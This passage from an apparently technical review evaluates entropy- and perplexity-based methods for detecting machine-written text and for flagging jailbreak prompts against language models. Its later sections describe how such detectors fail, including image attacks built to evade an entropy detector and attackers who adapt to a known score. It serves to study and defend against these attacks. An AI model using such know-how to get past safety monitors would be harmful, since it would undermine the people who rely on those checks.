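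The size of the difference depends on how the software samples. If a model samples at temperature 1 and excludes no tokens, the surprisal of its text, measured by the same model, equals the entropy on average. Most systems lower the temperature or exclude improbable tokens, which brings the average surprisal below the entropy.

### Token rank and entropy

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a tool that runs a text through a model such as GPT-2. At each position it records the probability of the actual token, the token's rank among all candidates, and the entropy of the model's predicted distribution. It colours words ranked in the top 10 green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red and the rest purple. Machine-written text is mostly green and yellow.

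In a small test with 50 articles from each of six sources, human writers used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as machines did. A classifier based on the four colours had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one based on average probability. The accuracy of 35 students rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. However, all the students judged the uncoloured texts first and had a short tutorial before the coloured ones, so practice may explain part of the gain.

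Entropy was much less useful, and researchers disagree on whether high or low entropy indicates machine text. Gehrmann and colleagues found low entropy in machine text but note that a 2008 study found the opposite. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine text edited by experts, includes a baseline that treats high entropy as a sign of machine text. The table gives average AUROCs for several measures that Mitchell, Lee and colleagues tested in *DetectGPT* (2023) on text from five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters.

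| Measure | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Average log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Entropy helped slightly in detecting machine-written news, but its relationship to machine authorship was reversed for stories. Entropy reflects how many continuations a context allows, which depends on the subject and genre as well as the writer.

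### Perplexity and burstiness

Perplexity depends on the words the writer chose, and a low value suggests that a machine wrote the text. GPTZero originally combined it with burstiness, on the theory that people mix predictable and surprising sentences more than models do. A simple measure of burstiness is the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities divided by their mean. If four sentences have perplexities of 10, 50, 20 and 40, the mean is 30 and the burstiness is 0.53. Sentences at 28, 32, 30 and 30 have the same mean but a burstiness of only 0.05.

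*To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) argues that GPTZero's measure was too coarse because human writing also fluctuates from one token to the next. The paper applies the same ratio to token ranks and probabilities. GPTZero has since changed its method. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the detector as a neural network trained on human and machine text, so explanations based on perplexity and burstiness are out of date.

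### Probability curvature

DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model, T5, replaces about 15% of the words, usually a hundred separate times, and the suspected source model scores every version. The result is

d = log p(passage) − average of log p(altered versions)

which Mitchell and colleagues then divide by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. If a model wrote the passage, it has probably already used words that it rates highly, so most changes lower the probability. Changes to a human passage may lower or raise it. The name "curvature" comes from picturing log-probability as a landscape in which machine text sits near the top of a hill and the ground falls away in most directions.

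Scoring a hundred versions is slow. Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, keeps the passage fixed and asks at each position how the actual token compares with the alternatives that the model might have chosen there. When one model does all the work, the score is

d = Σ (entropy − surprisal) / √(Σ variance of the surprisal)

with the sums taken over all positions. Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects on average, so the score is positive when the writer's choices were more predictable than expected. In tests on five older models, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50 and likelihood alone had 0.87, but Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.99. Entropy is therefore useful as a baseline for each position, although it has no value as a detector by itself. Fast-DetectGPT also ran about 340 times faster than the original method.

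By this formula, text that a model samples at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens should score about zero when the same model scores it. Bao and colleagues report typical values of around 3 for machine text and zero for human text. The software that generated their samples probably excluded improbable tokens. If so, part of the detector's success is due to the sampling settings.

### Comparing perplexity with cross-perplexity

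An unusual prompt can defeat a detector that relies on perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable given the prompt, but a detector that computes perplexity from the answer alone gives the combination a high score and can mistake the text for human writing.

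Their detector, Binoculars, uses two similar models to estimate how surprising any continuation would be in that context. If q is the scoring model's distribution and p is the other model's, the score is

B = average of −log q(actual token) / average of −Σ p log q

Binoculars divides the log-perplexity of the text by the log cross-perplexity, which is the scoring model's average surprisal over the other model's predictions. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the two models were identical, the denominator would be the average entropy, so Binoculars would divide surprisal by entropy, while Fast-DetectGPT subtracts one from the other.

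The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector using perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of 3.0. Because the score was below the threshold of 0.901, Binoculars correctly classified the text as machine-written. At the same cross-perplexity, the text would have needed a log-perplexity above 2.7 to be classified as human-written.

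A smaller example with four positions allows a direct comparison of the measures. At each position, the scoring model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Text A uses the first candidate three times and the second once. Text B uses the first candidate twice and each of the others once.

| Measure | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
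| Average rank | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 1.95 | 3.18 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.38 | −1.01 |
| Binoculars | 0.72 | 1.25 |

Every measure except entropy rates Text A as more machine-like.

Hans and colleagues reported that the Binoculars detector caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. It can mistake famous texts for machine-written ones because models have memorised them and so assign them high probability. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and the detector placed 3 of 11 famous texts on the machine side of the threshold.

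### Results on current models

Those figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Perplexity-based detectors have had mixed results on newer text. Binoculars ranked texts in reverse in one of the 2026 tests described earlier, but it did better than Fast-DetectGPT on text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max in *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. Studies should also report which scoring models they use. *SPADE* (2026) runs both detectors with three pairs of scoring models, from the Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families.

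The best recent results come from detectors that do not compute an entropy-based score. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used data from 24 benchmarks to compare trained detectors with general chatbots asked who wrote a text. Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. With a sample of that size, Pangram's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%.

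One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the finding that general chatbots match Pangram does little to promote it. The chatbots became this accurate only recently. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Models may have seen public benchmarks during training, so Desai and colleagues also used newer texts. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Gemini flagged as machine-written 0.5% of the 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram had labelled human. Other chatbots flagged up to 5%. Nobody has verified who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

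*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, also found no false positives when it tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts. Both detectors caught every text that the researchers generated with three recent models. With only 200 human texts, though, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Detectors can wrongly flag human text more often outside benchmarks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human text on benchmarks and found higher false-positive rates on ordinary web pages. According to the paper, its method overstates these rates because it counts any machine text already in the control pages as human.

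A detector's false positive rate also depends on which of its labels are counted as evidence of AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". Counting "mixed" labels raised Pangram's false positive rate sharply, and for GPTZero, also counting less confident labels raised the rate about tenfold.

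Text that a person drafted and a model polished is harder to classify, partly because there is no agreed definition. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as machine-written, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Fable 5.2 classified polished texts with 81% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for fully machine-written text. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after more extensive editing, so the researchers did not score it on polished texts.

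### Why a watermark needs entropy

A provider can make its model's text easier to detect by adding a watermark. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, propose a method that works as follows at each position:

1. The software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list.
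3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then samples as usual.

A detector that has the rule for making the lists can recreate them and count the green tokens. It does not need the model. In a text of T tokens, G of them green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. A threshold of z = 4 requires at least 129, which an unwatermarked text would reach about 3 times in 100,000.

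The watermark works only where the model has several plausible tokens to choose from. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of picking a green token by 7.4. If many tokens are equally likely and half are green, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to 88%. After "Barack", however, a model might give "Obama" a probability of 0.99. If "Obama" is on the red list and everything else is green, the model still writes "Obama" 93% of the time. A δ large enough to prevent this would force the model to write something wrong.

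Shannon's entropy does not quite capture how much room there is for a watermark. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1. The entropy is 1.25 nats, more than the 1.10 for three equally likely tokens, but the model nearly always picks the same token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore use what they call spike entropy,

S = Σ p / (1 + mp)

where m depends on γ and δ and is 0.76 in this example. The spike entropy is 0.63 for the distribution with one dominant token and 0.80 for the three equal ones, which gives the right order.

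They prove that a watermarked text contains, on average, at least

γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

green tokens, where α is e to the power δ and S is now the average spike entropy. Their test used 200-token continuations of news-like text, with an average S of 0.807. The formula guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens, and the actual average was about 160. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts, and it caught every one of the three-quarters with the highest spike entropy.

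If every token were certain, S would fall to 0.57 and the guaranteed average to 100, which is what chance alone would produce. Between these extremes, lower entropy requires a longer text. At S = 0.807, the guaranteed average reaches the threshold after about 90 tokens, but at S = 0.65 it takes about 760. Computer code often has low entropy. *CATMark* (2025) explains that a model writing code is often highly confident about the next token, so watermarked code contains fewer green tokens and may escape detection.

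Unlike perplexity, the watermark test does not put writers with a plain style at greater risk of being falsely flagged, because its false positive rate depends on the random lists and not on how predictable the writing is. Repeated phrases are an exception, because the same pair of words always gets the same colour, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once. The test cannot detect text from models whose providers add no watermark. Rewriting a text weakens both watermarks and the other detectors.

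### The dispute over the limits of detection

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that every detector, whatever its method, satisfies

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At any threshold, the share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. The area under the highest ROC curve that satisfies this limit is the upper bound on the area under any detector's ROC curve.

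When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC cannot exceed 0.68. To meet a practical standard, such as catching 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones, the TV must be at least 0.89.

The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to test because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, but they offer two experiments. In one, larger networks came closer to an artificial language with sequences of three tokens. In the other, the researchers merged the whole vocabulary into five groups and found that larger versions of GPT-2 had a smaller estimated distance from web text. Merging tokens can only hide differences, so the true distance may not have fallen with the estimate.

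Mitchell and colleagues doubted the assumption because DetectGPT worked well even on the largest public models they tested. They suggested that training on human feedback might also break the link between a model's ability and its closeness to human text. Recent results are stronger evidence against the assumption. On Desai and colleagues' benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of machine texts and flagged 0.01% of human ones, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. Current models are far more capable than GPT-2, but their ordinary output is evidently still easy to tell from human writing. The assumption may hold better for a model trained to imitate particular people, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues also consider.

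Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that a detector can examine more than one text. (The lead author is not the Chakraborty of the AI Detectability Index.) If n independent texts come from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to

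(1/TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

so halving the distance requires about four times as many texts.

A detector that flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts is nearly useless on a single text. But an analyst who has 25 texts from each account, and accuses an account when the detector flags most of its texts, would catch 85% of machine accounts and wrongly accuse 15% of human ones. With 101 texts per account, the figures are 98% and 2%.

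This argument also assumes that all the texts come from one source, but a real account may mix human and machine writing. It assumes that the texts are independent, although Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to related texts, though more of them are needed. The best possible detector must also know the distributions of both human and machine text, which no real detector does. A platform investigating a suspected bot may have hundreds of posts, but a teacher often has one essay, whose sentences are closely related.

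The experiments generally support the claim that detection improves with length, but one result looks suspiciously high. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, two independent texts should raise it to only about 0.81. The pairs in the training and test data may have shared some texts, which could explain the difference.

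### False accusations against non-native writers

Human writing can also have low perplexity if the writer uses a limited vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

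The researchers then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. Perplexity rose, and the share flagged as machine-written fell to 12%, even though a machine had now edited the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This is weaker evidence of false positives, because a machine had rewritten those essays.

Because the two groups of students also differed in age, task and topic, Liang and colleagues compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers from a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Authors in countries where English is not the native language wrote abstracts with lower perplexity, even after the researchers adjusted for review scores. Liang and colleagues strongly caution against using such detectors to assess students.

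Later tests suggest that the bias depends on the detector, the length of the text and the language. Most of the detectors in the 2023 study used GPT-2. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on original and grammar-corrected versions of essays from a website for English learners, and it correctly classified 99.67% of each set as human-written. Turnitin, assessing its own product, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

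*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays in Czech by non-native speakers, by contrast, have higher entropy on average, and so are less predictable, than those by native speakers. A rule that treats predictable text as machine-written would therefore tend to wrongly flag native speakers more often.

Comparing groups of writers cannot fully separate language ability from subject matter or personal habits. *Style as a Confound* (2026) addresses this by comparing original and language-edited versions of the same academic texts, which keeps the author and content constant. There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for machine-written text, but researchers have not shown that such writing has unusually low perplexity.

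## Entropy as a sign of adversarial attack

Perplexity, which helps identify machine-written text, can also reveal an attack on a model if the attacker's prompt is improbable enough. Predicting whether the attack will succeed is a different task, which requires a score that is higher for models whose safety training is likely to fail, or for prompts likely to make it fail.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) sent the same 100 attack prompts to six open models. Four models refused every prompt, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. A prompt's perplexity under a fixed reference model is the same whichever model receives it, so it cannot explain why some models were so much more vulnerable than others. Researchers have mostly tested entropy as a detector of attacks, and there is much less evidence that it predicts vulnerability.

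### Altered images and uncertain classifiers

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In 2018, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal examined whether the classifier's uncertainty could be used to detect such images. They ran a classifier several times on the same image, switching off random parts each time, so that each run produced its own probability distribution. The entropy of the average of these distributions is called the predictive entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate distributions from it gives the mutual information, which measures how much the runs disagree.

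If two runs each assign "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5, the predictive entropy is 0.69 nats but the mutual information is zero, because the runs give the same probabilities. If one run assigns "cat" a probability of 1 and the other assigns "dog" a probability of 1, both measures are 0.69 nats. Mutual information is better for detecting unfamiliar images because it excludes ordinary ambiguity, as in the first case.

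In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detectors, including one based on this kind of uncertainty, and found that attackers could get past every one if they knew how it worked. A detector's success against attackers who are unaware of it is therefore weak evidence that it will stop attackers who have studied it.

### Perplexity of the prompt

For language models, the simplest detector flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed it in 2023, found that nearly 90% of the strings produced by one automated attack had a perplexity above 1,000. They acknowledged that the method fails on attack prompts that people write.

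In *MirrorShield*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter against ten attacks on three models. The filter completely stopped the attack that produces gibberish, cutting its success rate on Vicuna from 90% to zero. The other nine attacks succeeded just as often with the filter as without it.

The audit by Pratap and colleagues used fluent prompts, and their filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 successful attacks. The records cover only 100 different prompts, each tested on six models and at five thresholds, so the true detection rate for such prompts could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers report that the attack prompts were no more surprising than ordinary ones, so lowering the threshold would mostly flag ordinary users.

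The attack success rate was 13.3% without the filter and 11.5% with it, although the filter blocked nothing. The difference can only come from variation between runs or in how the software judged the answers. The four other defences the audit tested on single prompts changed the average by less than three percentage points in either direction, so those changes may be mostly noise too.

A perplexity filter is still worth having where gibberish attacks are a concern, because it needs only one pass of a small model.

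### Surprisal at the start of the response

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, look at the model's response instead of the prompt. They reason that safety training makes a model confident both when it answers an ordinary request and when it refuses a harmful one. A successful attack should produce text unlike either, and the model should be less certain in predicting it.

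Their detector is called SENTRY. The name stands for a phrase that includes "semantic entropy", but the detector does not sample several answers or group them by meaning. It generates ten tokens, always choosing the most probable, and computes

score = Σ w × (−log p)

where p is the probability of each token and w is its importance. To find the importance, the software removes the token and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, then scales the values so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and importances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.02 + 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.48 nats. The unweighted average would be 0.34. The score is a weighted surprisal, and because the software always picks the likeliest token, it can never exceed the equally weighted average of the token entropies.

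The researchers used three kinds of prompts, with 50 of each. The table shows the average score for the middle half of each group and the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Direct harmful requests | Attack prompts | Direct requests not refused | Attacks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
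| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

For the first six models, attacks scored three to eight times as high as ordinary requests. The threshold was the 75th percentile of the scores for ordinary requests, so setting it requires no examples of attacks, but it flags a quarter of ordinary requests by design. On Llama 3, it caught every successful attack, and 72% of its flags were correct in a test where a third of the prompts were attacks. A service that received 10,000 ordinary requests a day could expect about 2,500 false alarms.

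In a second test with 600 prompts, SENTRY's F1 for attacks was 0.77 to 0.82 on the four Llama models and Mistral. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.05 to 0.54 on the same models. But like SENTRY, it processed only the first ten tokens of each response, which seldom contain anything harmful. The comparison supports using SENTRY for early warning, but does not show that it would beat a classifier that processes the whole response.

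The format of the attack prompts may explain much of the effect. The researchers altered the harmful requests with the same few transformations and left the ordinary requests unchanged. For the DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the attack scores are both 0.81. At least half the responses therefore had nearly the same score, most likely because they opened with the same ten tokens. If so, the score reflects how the model responds to the unusual format, whatever the request. Applying the same transformations to harmless requests would test this.

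The success figures may also include harmless responses, because the software counted an attack as successful if the first ten tokens of the response contained no refusal phrase.

### When a model always refuses or always complies

Semantic entropy can miss attacks, just as it can miss repeated errors. It is zero whether all the sampled responses are refusals or all give the same harmful instructions.

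Suppose the software sorts responses only into refusals and compliant answers. A model that complies 5% of the time has the same entropy, 0.20 nats, as one that complies 95% of the time. The maximum, 0.69 nats, occurs at 50%. As an attack becomes more effective, the entropy rises and then falls back to zero. Grouping the compliant answers by content would add some entropy, but the amount would depend on how many different answers the request allows, not on how dangerous they are.

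Rubenbauer and colleagues come closest to testing this, although they measure the confidence of one response rather than the agreement among several. Llama 2's stock refusals scored 0.01, far below the scores of its ordinary answers. Falcon3 refused every attack, and its score stayed below the level for ordinary requests. The detector would therefore miss most of these attempts, though this matters little when the attack fails.

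Vicuna is the more serious case. It had only light safety training, and its average score was slightly lower for attacks than for ordinary requests. SENTRY caught a third of the successful attacks on it. The researchers respond that their method relies on safety training and is not meant for models without it. Even so, a model that complies readily and confidently is the one whose owner most needs a warning, and this score gives the least warning there. (The counts for Vicuna and Mistral are less certain than the others, because neither model uses a standard refusal phrase that the software could search for.)

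### Comparing a prompt with harmless ones

MirrorShield, by Pu and colleagues, uses attention entropy. When a language model processes a token, it gives weights to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. Attention entropy is the entropy of these weights, so it measures how widely the model draws on its context rather than how uncertain it is about the next token.

The method compares the prompt with harmless prompts of the same form:

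1. A specially trained model writes several "mirrors", which are harmless sentences with the same length and grammar as the prompt. GPT-4o checks them.
2. The software calculates the attention entropy at every token of the prompt and of two mirrors.
3. It averages the difference between the two mirrors over all the tokens, and divides this by the average difference between the prompt and the first mirror.
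4. If the ratio is below a threshold of about 0.8, the software treats the prompt as risky. It then simplifies the prompt and puts further questions to the model before allowing an answer.

Suppose the mirrors differ from each other by 0.20 nats on average. A prompt that differs from the first mirror by 0.21 nats has a ratio of 0.95 and passes. One that differs by 0.50 nats has a ratio of 0.40 and fails.

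MirrorShield reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 73% to 4% on Vicuna, from 73% to 2% on Mistral and from 32% to 1% on Llama 2. The model's answers to harmless requests were almost as good as before. The ratio correctly classified 97% of 200 prompts, half of which were attacks, but the researchers chose the threshold using the same prompts.

The ratio can be low just because two mirrors happen to be very similar. If each sentence had a single entropy, and the prompt were as harmless as its mirrors, the ratio would be below 1 half the time. If the entropies were also normally distributed, it would be below 0.8 about 42% of the time. Averaging over many tokens makes the ratio steadier, so false alarms should be most common for short prompts. MirrorShield limits the harm from false alarms by questioning the model further instead of refusing outright.

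Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, also argue that the absolute value of attention entropy is unreliable, because a harmless prompt may spread attention widely and a short malicious one may concentrate it. They instead compare the entropy while the model generates its response with the entropy as it read the end of the same prompt. If the difference stays high over several tokens, their software weakens or reverses the change that one layer makes to the model's activations.

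Across seven types of attack, this raised the share of attempts that the defence stopped from 38% to 97% on Llama 3.1, from 41% to 98% on Qwen2.5 and from 30% to 89% on Gemma 2. The models also refused fewer harmless requests on sensitive topics. The gain was much smaller on some other models, such as Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, where the share rose from 67% to 68%.

When Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with the prompt's own baseline, the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 refused rose from 1.4% to 77.8%. This is good evidence against using raw attention entropy as an alarm, but weaker evidence that entropy can be used to detect attacks. None of the four reduced versions they tested replaced the entropy signal with a constant, so some of the benefit might come from weakening that layer regardless of the signal.

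They also report AUROCs close to 1.0 for attention entropy at the best layers, but these come from comparing harmful requests with school mathematics problems, which also differ in topic, style and length. The entropy may therefore be responding to those differences rather than to harmfulness.

### Entropy trends in the middle layers

Researchers can also compute entropy from a model's intermediate layers. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (June 2026) used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations directly to the step that normally produces the model's final predictions. This gives a next-token distribution at that layer, and therefore an entropy, for every position in the prompt.

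They then used three measures to test whether entropy rises or falls over the course of the prompt. Kendall's τ is the average score across all pairs of positions, where a pair scores +1 if the later entropy is higher and −1 if it is lower. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between position and the rank of the entropy. Their monotonicity measure is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction associated with harmful prompts. For entropies of 3, 2, 2.5 and 1, entropy falls in five of the six pairs, so τ is −0.67. It falls in two of the three steps, so monotonicity is 0.67 if harmful prompts are associated with falling entropy.

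The researchers tested three models on harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairings of a harmful and a harmless dataset, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Model | Layer | Direction for harmful prompts | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
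|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 32 | Entropy falls | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 of 36 | Entropy falls | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 7B | 19 of 28 | Entropy rises | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.800 |

The 69% figure is the average of the best positions in the three models, and the useful range was broad, from about 50% to 85%. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the AUROC of τ from 0.796 to 0.458 for Gemma but only from 0.752 to 0.743 for Qwen, so the benefit of a middle layer depends on the model.

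Averages generally did worse than τ because they discard the order of the values. Entropies of 3, 2, 2.5 and 1 have the same mean when reversed, but τ changes from −0.67 to +0.67. In the comparison of UltraChat with AdvBench, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.62 for Gemma, while τ stayed between 0.79 and 0.83. Mean entropy was still useful, and it beat τ for Qwen, but its performance varied more across models.

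Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to differences in typical entropy between models. That cannot be the reason, because they calculated each AUROC within one model, and a change of scale does not affect the order of the scores. The comparison also favoured the trends, because it used the layer where they did best, while mean entropy did best at the final layer.

A falling entropy trend is a warning sign in Llama and Qwen but reassuring in Gemma, and the researchers do not explain why. Applying the Llama rule to Gemma would reduce the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.204. The researchers determined each direction from separate data. A user with a new model would need labelled examples to do the same, and might have to repeat the check after further training.

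The three harmful sets consist mainly of direct harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and the researchers did not check whether any prompt made a model misbehave. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, which have not had the safety training that jailbreaks are designed to bypass. The results therefore concern whether the trends can identify a certain kind of prompt, and do not show whether they can detect a successful attack.

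Those prompts may stand out for some reason other than their harmfulness. When the researchers repeated the test with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that were written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma. On Llama, when the harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT, it was 0.09, so the harmless prompt looked more suspicious in 91% of pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure and not its intent.

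Prompt length is one structural feature that could produce such a signal. Suppose entropy in any text falls steadily over the first ten tokens and then fluctuates at random at a lower level. On average, τ would be −0.98 for a prompt of 12 tokens and −0.10 for one of 200. Short harmful requests would then stand out from long ordinary ones regardless of content. The study does not compare the trends with length or perplexity, but it lists both as baselines for future work.

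### Attackers who know the score

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, provide the clearest test of an entropy score against attackers who take it into account. *The Great Contradiction Showdown* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that divides an image into two regions and calculates the entropy of the pixel brightnesses in each. It repeats this for several divisions and keeps the largest difference between the two entropies. A region of one solid colour has an entropy of zero and a region with equal numbers of black and white pixels has 1 bit, so the difference between them is 1 bit. The detector calculates entropy from the image alone, without using the model under attack.

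The detector distinguished one published set of attack images from natural photographs with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99, and a second set with 0.79 to 0.96. When the researchers produced their own attack images designed to evade the detector, the AUROC fell to between 0.45 and 0.62, which is close to chance.

They argue that an attacker pays for this stealth with a lower success rate, and use Fano's inequality from information theory to support the claim. If X is the response the attacker wants and I is the information that the text and image give about it, then

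chance of failure ≥ (H(X) − I − 1) / log |X|

where |X| is the number of possible responses and all quantities are in bits. With 1,730 possible responses, an entropy of 10 bits and 5 bits of information, the attack must fail at least 37% of the time. Kao and colleagues claim that making the two regions' entropies more alike reduces I. That step is doubtful, because two halves of an image can have exactly the same entropy and still contain a perfectly legible message.

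The experimental evidence for the trade-off is mixed. On Google's Gemini, the stealthier images succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 25% for the easily detected set. On ChatGPT-4o, both sets succeeded about 1% of the time. Stealth plausibly makes attacks somewhat less effective, but an attacker may accept that to avoid detection.

The entropy scores for language models have not been tested against adaptive attacks. Rubenbauer et al. assume that attackers will not adapt to SENTRY, and warn that knowing the method could help them do so. Nikolenko et al. and Dang et al. leave adaptive attacks to future work, and the ten existing attacks used to test MirrorShield were designed without knowledge of it. Given what happened to the image detectors, the success rates reported for the language-model scores are best read as results against attackers who do not know about the score.

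### Do hallucinations and jailbreaks have a common cause?

A single entropy score for both hallucination and vulnerability would make more sense if the two failures had the same origin. In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim that the two do share an origin. They describe a jailbreak as an attempt to maximise the probability of a harmful output, and a hallucination as a shift of the model's attention onto the wrong part of the input. They express each as a loss, which an optimiser tries to reduce. The jailbreak loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the target output. The hallucination loss is the sum of −log A, where A is the attention on a chosen position, and a term for all the other positions, which is weighted by λ.

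The paper's proof that the two losses approach the same limit assumes that the competing tokens' logits and the competing attention weights shrink towards zero, but these assumptions do not guarantee the result. As the competing attention weights approach zero, A approaches 1 and its loss approaches zero. The jailbreak loss does not necessarily do the same, because a token with a logit of zero still has a nonzero probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a target logit of 10 and every other logit at zero, the target has a probability of only 0.41 and the jailbreak loss is 0.90. The limits agree only if the target's logit also becomes very large.

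The proof also requires λ to approach zero. A second argument, that the two losses push the input in similar directions, requires λ to be large, so the two results apply to different versions of the hallucination loss.

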